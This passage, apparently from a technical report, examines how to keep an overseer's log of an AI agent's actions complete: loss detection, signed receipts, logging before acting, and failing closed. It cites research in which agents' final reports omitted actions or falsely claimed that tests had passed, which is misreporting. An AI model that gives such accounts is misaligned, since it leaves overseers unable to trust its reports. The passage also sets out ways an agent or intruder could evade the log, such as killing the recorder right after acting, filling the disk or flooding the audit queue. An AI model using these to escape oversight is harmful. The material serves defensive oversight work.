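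Another version uses only 200 to 600 bytes. The sender keeps a few hundred counters, all starting at zero. For each packet it sends, it uses the secret key to choose a counter and whether to add or subtract one. The receiver does the same with its own counters for each packet that arrives. Subtracting one set from the other cancels every packet that both sides handled. The sum of the squares of the differences estimates how many packets the path lost or added. An attacker can't hide a loss by adding a fake packet, because without the key they can't predict which counter it will change.

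The researchers show that the receiver must have a secret that an attacker on the path doesn't know. Otherwise, the attacker could run the receiver's part of the protocol and acknowledge everything without delivering any of it.

For a log of 10,000 entries, 7,500 probes would be three-quarters of the log, so sampling saves little. The 1% alarm level would also let an attacker remove dozens of entries. Goldberg and colleagues accept a threshold because exact counting is hard on links that carry millions of packets a second. An agent's log entries usually arrive slowly enough for the recorder to number and authenticate each one, which gives the overseer an exact count.

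### Finding the faulty link

Suppose entry 5 disappears on its way from the recorder through relay A and relay B to the collector, and the firm wants to know where. *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet* (Barak, Goldberg and Xiao, 2009) presents protocols that find the link on which a message failed, even if some of the machines along the path send false reports.

The recorder can trace a failure to the link between two relays, but it can't identify which relay was responsible. Relay B might ignore everything relay A sends, or relay A might discard all traffic to and from relay B and falsely report that relay B had stopped answering. The recorder receives the same messages in both cases.

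Identifying the link that lost the messages doesn't show whether the loss was deliberate either. Barak and his co-authors don't require their protocols to distinguish attacks from accidents, because an attacker can always drop packets at a rate that looks like congestion. For simplicity, they also assume that each link loses messages independently, which excludes bursts of loss.

Their most precise protocol traces every lost message to a link, but every relay has to store a code for each message it forwards. Another protocol uses the counters described above to find links that lose an unusual share of traffic. It needs only one small set of counters at each relay and two extra messages per measurement period.

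Both protocols require keys at every relay, and the researchers prove that any secure protocol of this kind must give every relay some secret. They doubt that this is practical across the internet, where competing companies own the relays and have little reason to cooperate. It's easier for a firm that runs its own relays, but an administrator who controls both relay A and relay B can make the two relays' reports agree.

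### Proof and suspicion in PeerReview

The firm may also need to convince somebody else, such as a client or a court, that a machine misbehaved. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a system in which machines check one another and distinguish proof of misbehavior from suspicion. Each machine keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Other machines replay that log through a correct copy of the software and compare the results.

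A machine is *exposed* if another machine holds proof that it broke the rules, and only *suspected* if it hasn't acknowledged a message. Suppose a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It lends 5 units to one client and then, before getting any back, lends 8 to another. The two clients can combine its signed replies to prove that it promised more than it had. If the server never answers the second client, no message proves that it broke the rules, and the request may have been lost or the reply may be late.

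In PeerReview, a suspected machine can clear itself at any time by acknowledging the message. Until it does, the other machines can stop communicating with it. PeerReview never exposes a machine that followed the rules, as long as nobody has stolen its key.

Replaying a log only works for software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model often doesn't, so an overseer couldn't check an agent's decisions this way. A recorder is much simpler and could be written to behave predictably, so replay could check it. Guaranteeing that every fault eventually comes to light also limits PeerReview to several hundred machines, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes that number grow much more slowly.

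An omission is hard to prove to a third party because whoever reports it could have caused it. If the collector reports that entry 5 never arrived, the recorder may not have sent it or the collector may have discarded it, and the third party has no evidence to show which happened.

Signed statements can change that, by making a later omission contradict an earlier promise:

| Evidence | Status | Reason |
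|---|---|---|
| The collector signs a receipt for entry 5, then signs a supposedly complete log without it | Collector exposed | Its two statements conflict |
| The recorder signs a beacon for eight entries, then signs a final entry numbered 7 | Recorder exposed | Its two statements conflict |
| The recorder signs a beacon for eight entries, but entry 8 never arrives | Recorder suspected | The network may have lost the entry |
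| The beacons stop | Recorder suspected | The recorder, the network or an attacker may be responsible |

The collector's receipts must carry digital signatures, because either side could forge a message authentication code. A signed log that contradicts those receipts doesn't prove deliberate suppression, because the collector may have lost part of its disk by accident.

### Making selective dropping harder

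A relay can selectively drop the record of an email only if it can tell which message contains it. If the recorder encrypts each entry so that only the collector can read it, the relay has to guess. To have an even chance of removing entry 5, it must drop half of all messages, which in the log of 10,000 entries means about 5,000 gaps instead of the expected 10. If the recorder tries up to three times to send each entry and encrypts each copy afresh, the relay must drop about 79% of messages to have the same chance.

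Even when a message is encrypted, its length and any unencrypted labels can reveal what it is about. A long message may be the one containing the email's text, so the recorder should pad entries to a standard length. Figuera's protocol encrypts the contents of receipts but leaves the identifier of the service's key visible, so whoever runs the receipt log could withhold every receipt from the mail service without reading any of them.

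Timing is harder to hide. An attacker who sees the email leave the firm can drop everything the recorder sends in the next few seconds, which would look like a short outage. Sending entries in batches at fixed times makes this attack less precise, but the overseer sees the entries later. None of these measures helps if the attacker controls the recorder, because the attacker can then read every entry before it is encrypted.

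Sending each entry by **independent routes** makes it harder to suppress. Suppose the recorder sends one copy through the firm's network and another through a mobile connection, each with a 0.1% loss rate. Both copies will be lost by accident for only one entry in a million, and an attacker has to control both routes to suppress an entry. When only one copy arrives, the overseer can see what the other route lost. If the firm's network keeps losing entries for outside emails but delivers those for file listings, the overseer can test that pattern using the full contents of the missing entries, which arrived by the mobile connection. The routes have to be separate in practice, because two connections that share a relay or a power supply can fail together.

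Authenticated acknowledgements protect the recorder's own copy of each entry. Without authentication, an attacker could forge an acknowledgement for entry 5, and the recorder would delete the entry and stop resending it. Goldberg and colleagues criticise an earlier monitoring protocol, Listen, for this weakness. An attacker can still discard genuine acknowledgements, but the recorder will then keep its copy and resend the entry.

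**A challenge for a specific entry** can turn an unexplained gap into something more useful. The overseer sends the recorder a signed request for entry 5 with a deadline, preferably by a different route. There are several possible outcomes:

- The recorder sends the entry. If the log is a hash chain and the collector already holds entry 6, the overseer can check that the late entry matches the hash in entry 6. A version written to answer the challenge won't match.
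- The recorder has deleted the entry but produces the collector's signed receipt. The investigation then moves to the collector.
- The recorder signs a statement that entry 5 never existed, although it has already signed entry 6 with a link to it. This exposes the recorder.
- The recorder doesn't answer. It remains under suspicion, and the overseer can try again.

The recorder has to keep its copies long enough for this to work. If it deletes each entry as soon as it receives an acknowledgement, it should at least keep the signed receipt.

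### Does the overseer need to know the cause?

Accidental loss and deliberate suppression need different responses. A congested link needs an engineer, whereas an intruder may still have access to the firm's email. A firm that treated every lost message as an attack would soon have more cases than its investigators could handle, and would accuse some honest colleagues.

The overseer shouldn't use a guess about why an entry is missing to decide what the agent did. If entry 5 is missing, its contents are unknown whether an accident or an attack removed it. A monitor that has to produce a verdict by a deadline must therefore be able to return "unknown", and Kekatos and colleagues apply this to any missing event that could complete a violation, whatever removed it. A rule that excuses a certain number of "normal" losses would be worse. If the overseer ignored up to 10 gaps in every 10,000 entries,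 anybody who knew the rule could hide 10 emails whenever the network was working well.

Attackers can also exploit attempts to assign blame. Goldberg and colleagues point out that someone on a path can always make the path look worse than it is by discarding the receiver's reports. An intruder could do this to make an honest relay look guilty while the overseer ignores the machine the intruder controls.

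Overseers should treat all unresolved gaps alike when judging whether the log is complete, and use evidence about the cause to decide what to investigate. A person should review the gaps that remain after resending, starting with those that could hide the most harmful actions. A single gap just after the agent opened the fee file deserves attention before twenty gaps in a series of file listings, even though the twenty are less likely to occur by chance. Whether the agent should keep working during the review depends mostly on how disruptive it would be to stop it.

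Investigating more gaps may also change how people hide things. Somebody at the law firm who expects every gap to be investigated might decide not to send the email, or might send it through a webmail site that no recorder covers, which leaves no gap. So if unexplained gaps become rarer after the firm starts auditing more, the overseer can't assume that suppression has become rarer too. Some of the extra effort should go into comparing the log with records that the agent's team doesn't control.

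## Should an agent wait until its log entry is stored, and what do the guarantees cost?

Once an email has gone out, the overseer can only reconstruct what happened. A harness can make that easier by holding the email back until its entry is safe. There are three possible orders of work:

1. **Log afterwards.** The harness sends the email, and the recorder then writes an entry with the result.
2. **Log first.** The recorder writes an intention entry, which states what the agent is about to do, to its own disk. The harness sends the email, and the recorder writes an outcome entry.
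3. **Log first and wait.** The recorder also sends the intention entry to the collector, and the harness holds the email until the collector acknowledges that it has stored the entry.

In PunkGo, as Zhang describes it, the agent runs a command itself and then submits the result for recording. Several other harnesses from 2026 log before acting. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, makes this a rule for every tool call with side effects, and follows it in a desktop harness called Crewroom. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that stores its records before it starts any action they authorise. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that goes further, requiring a shared log to contain both an intention and votes from separate checking programs before another program carries the intention out.

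### What a crash leaves behind

Suppose the machine that runs the law firm's agent fails at about the time the agent emails its summary. What the overseer can learn depends on the order of work:

| When the machine fails | Log afterwards | Log first | Log first and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the email goes out | No entry | An intention without an outcome | An intention without an outcome |
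| Just after, and the disk survives | No entry | An intention without an outcome | An intention without an outcome |
| Just after, and the disk is lost | No entry | No entry, unless the collector already had it | An intention without an outcome |

If the recorder logs actions after they happen, a crash between sending an email and logging it leaves no trace of the email in the log. Accidental crashes rarely happen in such a short interval, but an agent with shell access might be able to send the email and kill the recorder immediately. If the recorder logs the intention to send the email first, that entry already exists when the agent kills the recorder.

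Which failures a log entry survives depends on where the recorder has put it. According to Joshi, handing an entry to the operating system protects it if the harness crashes, while forcing it onto the storage device also protects it from a power cut but takes longer. Crewroom uses the quicker method. LogAct can keep its log in memory, in a database on the same machine or in a remote store, but only the remote store survives the permanent loss of the machine.

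To guarantee that the overseer has a record before an email is sent, the harness has to wait for a collector on another machine to confirm that it has stored the record. Even then, the guarantee covers only emails that the agent sends through the harness.

### Why the outcome needs its own entry

An intention entry doesn't show that the action happened. The mail server may have refused the email, or the harness may have crashed before sending it, so an overseer who counted intentions would count some emails that never went out. The recorder also needs to write an outcome entry, with an identifier that links it to the intention. If an intention has no linked outcome, the overseer knows to check that action.

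Sometimes nobody can fill in the outcome. The mail server sends the email and the recorder writes the outcome on a different machine, so a crash can always happen between the two steps. Eisenach and colleagues say L3M can repair the agent's conversation after any crash, but that such a crash can still leave a call for the outside service to reconcile.

When the harness restarts, it can either repeat the action and risk sending the adviser the summary twice, or not repeat it and risk the adviser never receiving the summary. LogAct doesn't repeat actions automatically. The restarted program reports the crash in the log, and the model proposes steps to find out what happened. The checking programs vote on these steps as they would on any other action. Crewroom gives the model a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

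Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, an unreviewed preprint, measured how much these precautions help. The experiment used 96 saved model responses, in which an agent added an alert, updated a ticket or changed the state of a case. Xu injected crashes and other faults at chosen points, and a separate record showed what the target system had really done. The full version of the software had three precautions:

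- It recorded each action before starting it.
- It gave each action a permanent identifier, which the target used to reject repeats.
- After a crash, it asked the target whether the action had taken place.

In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials. When Xu switched off only the query to the target, the identifier still prevented repeats, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

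The experiment's target was a small database that Xu built to recognise identifiers and answer queries about them. A mail server may do neither, so the firm might have to check the agent's sent folder or ask the adviser. The trials also reused only 24 invented cases, so the results show how the mechanisms behave, but not how often real agents will need them.

An outcome entry can also be wrong if the recorder writes it too early. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom, the harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three attempts. A recorder shouldn't describe an action as stopped until it has confirmed that the program running it has ended.

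### The output commit problem

Engineers met the same difficulty in systems that recover from a crash by returning to an earlier saved state. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) point out that the outside world can't return to that state with the system. A printer can't take back a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. So before the system sends output, it has to make sure it could recover the state that output was sent from. This is called the output commit problem.

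The survey describes two main ways of keeping the necessary records. In pessimistic logging, a program waits after each unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, until the record of it is in safe storage. Other programs and the outside world can't see the event's effects before then. In optimistic logging, the program keeps running while it saves the records in the background, which makes normal operation faster but recovery harder. It still has to make sure the necessary records are stored before it sends anything to the outside world.

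An agent can use the same division. When it lists files or drafts a summary on its own disk, the recorder can send the entries in the background. Before the agent sends the email, the harness waits until the collector has stored the intention entry and every entry before it. One cumulative acknowledgement can confirm all of them. If the harness waited only for the email's own entry, the overseer might have a record of the email but not of the files the agent opened to write it.

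The survey also recommends saving each outside input before the program uses it, because the source may not be able to supply it again. This matters for an agent that acts on a web page or an incoming message. If the page later changes, a link to it won't show the overseer what the agent read.

Rollback recovery is meant to restart a program, so a disk that survives the crash is enough, but an overseer who distrusts the operator needs the record stored where the operator can't change it. Rollback recovery also depends on a program doing the same thing again when it receives the same events in the same order. A language model may not, so LogAct stores the model's replies and reuses them during recovery instead of calling the model again.

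### What should happen when the log can't be written?

If the harness waits for an acknowledgement and none arrives, it has to either block the agent's action (failing closed) or let the agent continue (failing open), which may leave no record of the action.

Operating systems have offered this choice for decades. Windows has a setting called CrashOnAuditFail, which is off by default. If an administrator turns it on and Windows can't write to its security log, the machine halts. After it restarts, only administrators can log on until one of them resets the setting. Linux lets an administrator choose whether a serious failure of its audit system produces no response, a warning or a halt. The default is a warning.

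The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has a requirement on preventing the loss of audit data that lets designers choose what a product does when storage is full. The product can ignore new events, overwrite the oldest records, or block the actions it would need to record. If it blocks them, it can exempt authorised users with special rights, since someone must be able to clear the disk.

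The main argument for failing closed is that breaking the log shouldn't let an attacker act unsupervised. The agent itself may be able to break it. If the harness allowed actions without a record, an agent with a shell could fill the recorder's disk with large files and then send unrecorded emails.

But failing closed makes the log a target for anyone who wants to stop the agent. An attacker who floods the collector or cuts its connection can halt every agent that depends on it, without breaking into any of them. Stopping in the middle of a task can also do damage. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a failure that leaves a database half migrated, and an agent that stopped at that point because it lost its log would leave the database in the same state. If the agent is responding to a break-in, blocking it may help the intruder.

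Ordinary outages also add up. A collector that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an agent that has to wait can't act during that time. Adding a second collector can make this better or worse:

| What the harness waits for | Expected stoppage in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| One collector | 43 minutes |
| Either of two collectors | 2.6 seconds |
| Both of two collectors | 86 minutes |

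These figures are valid only if the two collectors fail independently. If they share a network connection or a software fault, waiting for either one will stop the agent for more than a few seconds. Waiting for both gives the overseer two copies of every intention before the agent acts, but doubles the expected stoppage.

Failing closed also has to happen before the action to prevent it. Xu's full version stored part of its evidence after the action and refused to mark the action as complete without it. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 trials on each operating system ended with missing evidence and an unresolved action. The refusal kept the software from reporting an outcome without enough evidence, but the target had already received the request.

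### Which actions should wait?

The best compromise for most agents is to wait only before consequential actions. The law firm's harness could wait before it emails the summary and before it deletes the file. If each acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds, those two waits would add 100 milliseconds to the eight-step task, while waiting before every step would add 400. During an outage, the agent could continue reading and drafting while the recorder kept entries on its own disk, but the agent couldn't send anything.

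The firm has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential. L3M's rule for deciding which actions need review is a useful starting point. It lets the agent take an action without asking for approval when the harness can undo it, or when a permission has already limited what it can reach. For example, the harness can undo an edit to a file if there is a saved copy. An email to an outside adviser can't be undone, so the agent should wait until the log entry is stored before sending it.

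Opening the fee file changes nothing on the disk, but the agent could later reveal its contents in an email. If the firm wants its record of who has seen confidential files to survive the loss of the machine, the harness also has to wait until the log entry is stored before opening them.

Shell commands are harder to classify, because their names don't always show what they will do. Joshi warns that even a command that shows a software project's status can run a program if the project's settings specify one. A harness should treat a command as consequential unless it can establish that the command is safe, or unless a sandbox prevents the command from reaching anything that matters.

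The firm should also limit how long the agent can continue without the collector. Otherwise an attacker who cuts the connection and later destroys the machine can erase the records of hours of minor actions that add up to something important. The firm might allow 15 minutes or 1,000 unacknowledged entries, whichever comes first. Its staff should be able to stop the agent, or finish a half-done task by hand, whatever the state of the log.

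### How long does logging take?

Waiting slows short actions proportionally much more than long ones. A 50-millisecond wait for an acknowledgement adds 2.5% to a two-second action but makes a 10-millisecond action six times as long. Most agents spend several seconds between actions while the model produces its next reply. When Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent write, compile and run a small program, the model took up most of the time, even when the log was stored across several regions.

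Local logging can be much faster than a round trip to a collector. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their Agent Flight Recorder on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain text logging, so the extra protection added about 28 microseconds. The slowest 1% of events took 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder sealed a batch and signed a transaction at every hundredth event. The agent doesn't have to wait for this work if the recorder does it in the background.

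Measured speeds vary widely between systems:

| System | Year and hardware | Entries or actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's tree-based log | 2009, on a dual-core desktop from 2007 | 1,750 |
| PunkGo | 2026, on a 20-core Intel desktop with a solid-state drive | About 400 |
| Xu's full version, Linux | 2026, on a cloud machine with four virtual processors | 42 |
| Xu's full version, Windows | 2026, on a desktop writing to an external USB drive | 3 |

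Readers can't use the table to rank the designs, because the designs do different amounts of work for each entry. Crosby and Wallach's program spent 83% of its time on signatures. They estimated that signing fewer checkpoints, using faster signatures or moving the signing to other machines could raise its speed to 10,000 entries a second. PunkGo spends most of its 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action on storage. Xu's software checks permissions, records the action at several stages and seals the evidence. Its simplest version, which does almost none of this, handled 319 actions a second on Linux and 21 on Windows.

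The slowest cases can matter more than the typical one. On Windows, the median time for Xu's full version was 91 milliseconds longer than for the simplest, but the 95th percentile was 1.32 seconds longer. Xu didn't measure how much each safeguard and the USB drive contributed to the delay, so a firm would have to repeat the test on its own machines.

Almost any of these speeds would be fast enough for a single office agent. Even the 11 university servers whose messages Crosby and Wallach used in their test averaged only about 12 entries a second.

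Waiting for approval takes much longer than waiting for storage. LogAct can have a set of rules and a second language model check each intended action before the agent takes it. On a test of whether hidden instructions could mislead an agent, these checks made tasks take 82% longer and use 13% more tokens. An operator told that "logging first" is slow should find out whether the delay comes from the log or from the checks.

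Reading the log back also takes time. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's program could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries, but only 30 a second for entries scattered through a log of 80 million, which no longer fit in memory. PunkGo took 19 milliseconds to produce one proof from a log of 10,000 entries, and because it loads every hash each time, the delay grows in proportion to the log's length. That is fast enough for an occasional check but not for an auditor who wants to verify every entry in a large archive.

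### Entries lost under heavy load

A logging system's average speed doesn't show how well it handles a burst of activity. If a script opens thousands of files, a recorder in the operating system has to keep up with all of them.

Linux holds audit records in a queue of limited size until a separate program collects them. If the queue fills, Linux can briefly pause the programs producing the records. If that isn't enough, it drops records and counts how many it has lost. Suppose a script produces 10,000 records a second, the collecting program can handle 4,000, and the queue has room for 8,192. The queue fills in about 1.4 seconds. After that, without pauses, Linux loses 60% of new records until the script slows down.

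An intruder can exploit this by running a harmless script that generates many log entries, giving the record of one forbidden action a 60% chance of disappearing. The script would cause a real overload, so the loss would look like an ordinary result of overload.

Pausing the script is a mild form of failing closed. It keeps the records but makes the work take longer. At 4,000 records a second, a script that would have run for 10 seconds needs 25. If many agents share one queue, an agent that writes many records can slow down all the others. Giving each agent its own queue confines the slowdown to the agent that caused it, and a separate queue for consequential actions prevents thousands of file listings from pushing out the record of an email.

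### Storage and anchoring

Storage is rarely the largest overhead. The Agent Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for plain text logging, so 100,000 events take up 51 megabytes instead of 27. Xu's full version needed about 10 kilobytes more per action than the simplest version. LogAct wrote about 80 kilobytes during a 30-second task, but 70 of those were the harness's standing instructions to the model, which LogAct had to store only once.

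A second record can grow much faster if it stores every request to the model in full, because a harness typically sends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the instructions take up 70 kilobytes and each of 200 model calls adds 5 kilobytes to the conversation. Storing only what is new takes about 1.1 megabytes, while storing every request in full takes about 115 megabytes. LogAct stores only the additions. A proxy outside the harness could do the same by keeping one copy of each repeated passage, as long as it can still rebuild each request exactly.

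Anchoring the log on a public blockchain has a more visible price. Posting a fingerprint more often shortens the time during which an intruder could change recent events unnoticed, and each posting costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 postings on a test network and projected the price of anchoring 100,000 events, at one event per second:

| Events per batch | Longest exposure | Price on Ethereum | Price on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
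|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Reducing the exposure to a tenth multiplies the price by ten. The projection assumes that ether, Ethereum's currency, is worth $2,500 and that fees on the cheaper network are 1/3,000 of Ethereum's. Fees change constantly, so the ratios are more reliable than the dollar amounts. An agent that produces few events needs a time limit as well as a batch size, because at one event a minute, a batch of 100 would take 100 minutes to fill.

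Anchoring in this design fails open, so if the blockchain is unavailable, the agent continues and the period of exposure gets longer. This is reasonable when the collector already holds a copy of the entries, because the overseer loses only the outside proof for that period.

### Keys, and the privacy cost of a second copy

Every signature, authentication code and encrypted entry depends on a key that somebody has to create, protect, replace and destroy. An operator who loses a signing key can get a new one, as long as readers can learn to trust the new one. If the operator loses the only key to encrypted entries, nobody can read them, but each extra copy gives an intruder another place to find the key.

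The Agent Flight Recorder reduces the number of keys by deriving a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. Anyone who obtains a batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in that batch, and anyone who obtains the master secret can read the whole log.

This arrangement makes deletion harder. If a client asks the law firm to erase the details of one email, destroying that event's key doesn't work, because the batch key can produce it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch's key material. To keep reading the other 99 events, the firm would first have to save their keys separately. It would also have to ensure that nobody could recreate the batch key from the master secret.

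A second record also creates a second copy of whatever the agent handled. If a proxy stores every request to the model, it holds the contract, the letter and, once the agent has opened it, the fee file. More people can probably read those documents, because different staff must run the second record for it to be independent. If each store had a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 2%.

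If the second writer stores hashes instead of text, the overseer can't read emails that are missing from the agent's log, the ones they most need to see. Encrypting the full text with a key that a third person holds would let an investigator read it when there is a good reason.

Hashes can also reveal information. Someone who has a list of the firm's clients can hash each name and compare the results with the log. Hashing with a secret key prevents this, but then only people with the key can check a match. Even without any content, a list of times and recipients can reveal that the firm is advising a particular company before that is public.

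This risk often falls on people who did not choose to take it. The operator decides to keep a second record and the overseer benefits from it, but the documents belong to clients and to people who wrote to the firm. That is a good reason to keep full text for a shorter time than hashes, and to log each time somebody reads it.

The costs of the different guarantees fall on different people:

| Guarantee | Main cost | Who bears it |
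|---|---|---|
| Each entry arrives once and in order | About 2% more messages on a network that loses 1%, and disk space for unacknowledged entries | The operator |
| The overseer can tell silence from loss | A beacon from each recorder in every period, and "unknown" verdicts to follow up | The operator and the overseer |
| An intention survives a crash of the harness | One local write before each action, often about a millisecond | The operator |
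| The collector holds the intention before the agent acts | One round trip per action, and about 43 minutes of stoppage a month at 99.9% availability | Whoever is waiting for the agent's work |
| Somebody can establish the outcome after a crash | A way to look up past actions, and manual checks where there is none | The outside service and the operator's staff |
| Changes to old entries are detectable | About 28 microseconds and 240 bytes per event in the Agent Flight Recorder | The operator |
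| Readers can detect two versions of the log | A fee for each anchor, or the work of running witnesses | The operator and the witnesses |
| No burst of activity removes entries | Slower programs during the burst, or spare recording capacity | The agent's users or the operator |
| An independent record reveals omissions | A second system to run, and another copy of confidential material | Another team, and the people whose information it holds |

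## Can the person reading the log notice that something is missing?

A collector can hold every entry of the law firm's log while the overseer sees only some of them. Suppose the overseer opens the log the next morning and a filter left on from the day before shows only changes to files and records. The screen lists entries 4, 7 and 8, but not the email (entry 5). Because a filtered list always skips numbers, the overseer can't tell from the gap whether the filter hid entry 5 or the collector never had it. In a longer log, the email might also be on a third page that nobody opens.

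Shortened fields are harder to notice. Dai and colleagues found that one harness, Cline, shortened long file reads in 6 of 28 records. In other runs it did the reverse, cutting a tool's output to 8,000 characters before sending it to the model but keeping the full text in its record. Anyone reading that record would assume the model had seen text it never received.

Old entries may also be gone before anyone looks for them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, an interview about staff using AI tools without approval, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that firewall records of connections to AI services have often expired before investigators arrive. Some organisations took three days to discover that they had never kept the logs she asked for. This is only one practitioner's experience, but it's a good reason for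 a log viewer to state which dates it covers instead of showing an empty page.

### Entries that a search leaves out

Overseers usually search long logs. A search for outside emails might return entries 5, 212 and 340, each with a valid inclusion proof. The proofs show that those three entries are in the log, but not that the search found every outside email.

Figuera describes this problem for Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for an agent's actions. A match can be missing even if the company that runs the receipt log withholds nothing. The log may contain a receipt that its search index doesn't cover, which could happen with Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference. Or the owner may search one log when the receipts are in another. Figuera suggests three remedies, none of which Sello provides yet:

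- **The log signs its answer.** It states that the results include every match up to a given log length. This is cheap for the owner, but the log's software has to support it, and the statement could be false. If a missing receipt turns up later, the signature at least proves that the statement was wrong.
- **The owner downloads the whole log and searches that copy.** Nobody can then withhold a match without changing the log's root. Figuera calls this expensive. At 467 bytes per receipt, a log of 100 million receipts would take up about 47 gigabytes, although checking and decrypting 100,000 of the owner's own receipts would take only about 32 seconds.
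- **Services send each receipt to several logs, and the owner searches all of them.** Hiding a receipt then requires every one of those logs to cooperate. The price is several copies of everything, and more searches.

The law firm's log is small enough for the second remedy. The overseer can fetch entries 1 to 400, check that no number is missing, and only then search for emails.

### Can a careful reader spot an altered log?

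Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can notice a change from the log alone. They copied 115 records of programming tasks and altered each copy in one place. In 46 copies they removed something (such as a tool call), in 28 they changed something, and in 41 they added something that never happened. Three language models read the originals and the copies in separate sessions and judged whether each one had been altered. Twenty people did the same. Every copy received three human verdicts, and nobody saw both versions of a record.

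| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged | Copies with an omission flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the unaltered records. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful of the three but still missed half the alterations. DeepSeek flagged records with an omission barely more often than unaltered records.

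To make the alterations hard to spot, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 each altered copy beside its original and kept repairing the script that made the changes until the model couldn't pick out the altered copy significantly more often than chance. This took five rounds and cut the model's success rate from 84% to 57.5%. Early versions of the script had left clues, such as token counts that still included a deleted message, and a careless forger might leave them too. But some of the changed test results still had the original error details beside them, which a careful forger would have removed.

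The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, not professional auditors. Between 61% and 65% of their individual verdicts were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence fell by a quarter as they worked through their lists, but their accuracy barely changed.

Even Claude Sonnet 5's 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem, because most logs are unaltered. If 10 of 1,000 logs had been altered, the model would flag about 5 of them and about 51 of the 990 unaltered logs, so more than 90% of its warnings would be false.

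Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models directly whether records from the harness aider were faithful accounts of the run. Neither could tell honest records from those in which aider had left out the model's reply. Claude Sonnet 5 called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of 14 with the omission. DeepSeek called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, and 8 of 14 with the omission.

Claude Sonnet 5 did much better with an invented paragraph claiming that every test had passed, and called all 14 records that contained it unfaithful. DeepSeek called 11 of the 14 unfaithful, but it had also rejected 11 of 14 honest records, so its answers didn't separate these groups either. The records with the invented paragraph showed no output from any such tests, which was a reason for suspicion. An omission often leaves no such clue. Suspicion also depended on the question. When Claude Sonnet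 5 was asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

### Being right about the fault isn't the same as checking the log

When given the logs, the same models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. An overseer who gets good answers from a log could easily conclude that the log is sound.

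The models made this mistake about their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. A fixed set of rules then checked where each passage came from:

| Model | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 points |
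| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% | 55 points |

Even the figures in the middle column are too high, because they include tool output that the harness itself recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from material written outside the harness.

Also giving the models the independent ledger made little difference. The share of runs in which they named the fault changed by at most two points. Claude Sonnet 5's corroborated share rose by five points, and the other two models' fell slightly. The models quoted more material from outside the harness, but much of what they quoted from the ledger was a copy of the agent's own statements, which proved that the agent had made them but not that they were true.

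In two runs, adding the ledger led Claude Sonnet 5 to the wrong conclusion. A modified harness had shown the agent a false test result, and the fault was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the harness's record. When it also had the ledger, which repeated the false result, it reported that the agent had fixed the fault.

The researchers never gave the models the ledger and asked them to look for alterations, so the models might have done better with it. But a short script that compares the two records already finds most alterations, without having to judge which passages sound trustworthy.

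### Long logs and the agent's own summary

Few overseers will read a whole log. The runs in *Atlas* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing research agents, lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 documents and other items each. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they check agents' work by sampling it and using rules of thumb. Many people read only the agent's final message.

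That message leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the final reports from 5,115 real coding sessions with the logs of the agents' tool calls. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and a report mentioning them all would be as long as the log. But the agent chooses what to leave out. The law firm's agent could truthfully write "I summarised the contract and sent it to the adviser" without mentioning the fee file or the deleted summary.

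Some reports also contained claims that the log didn't support. According to one, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log recorded no upload. Having a second model check such claims isn't a reliable fix. In a sample of 99 claims, the checking model found support in the log for 67%, while a person found it for 36%. The checker was clearly too lenient, but the sample wasn't meant to represent all reports, so neither figure is a general rate.

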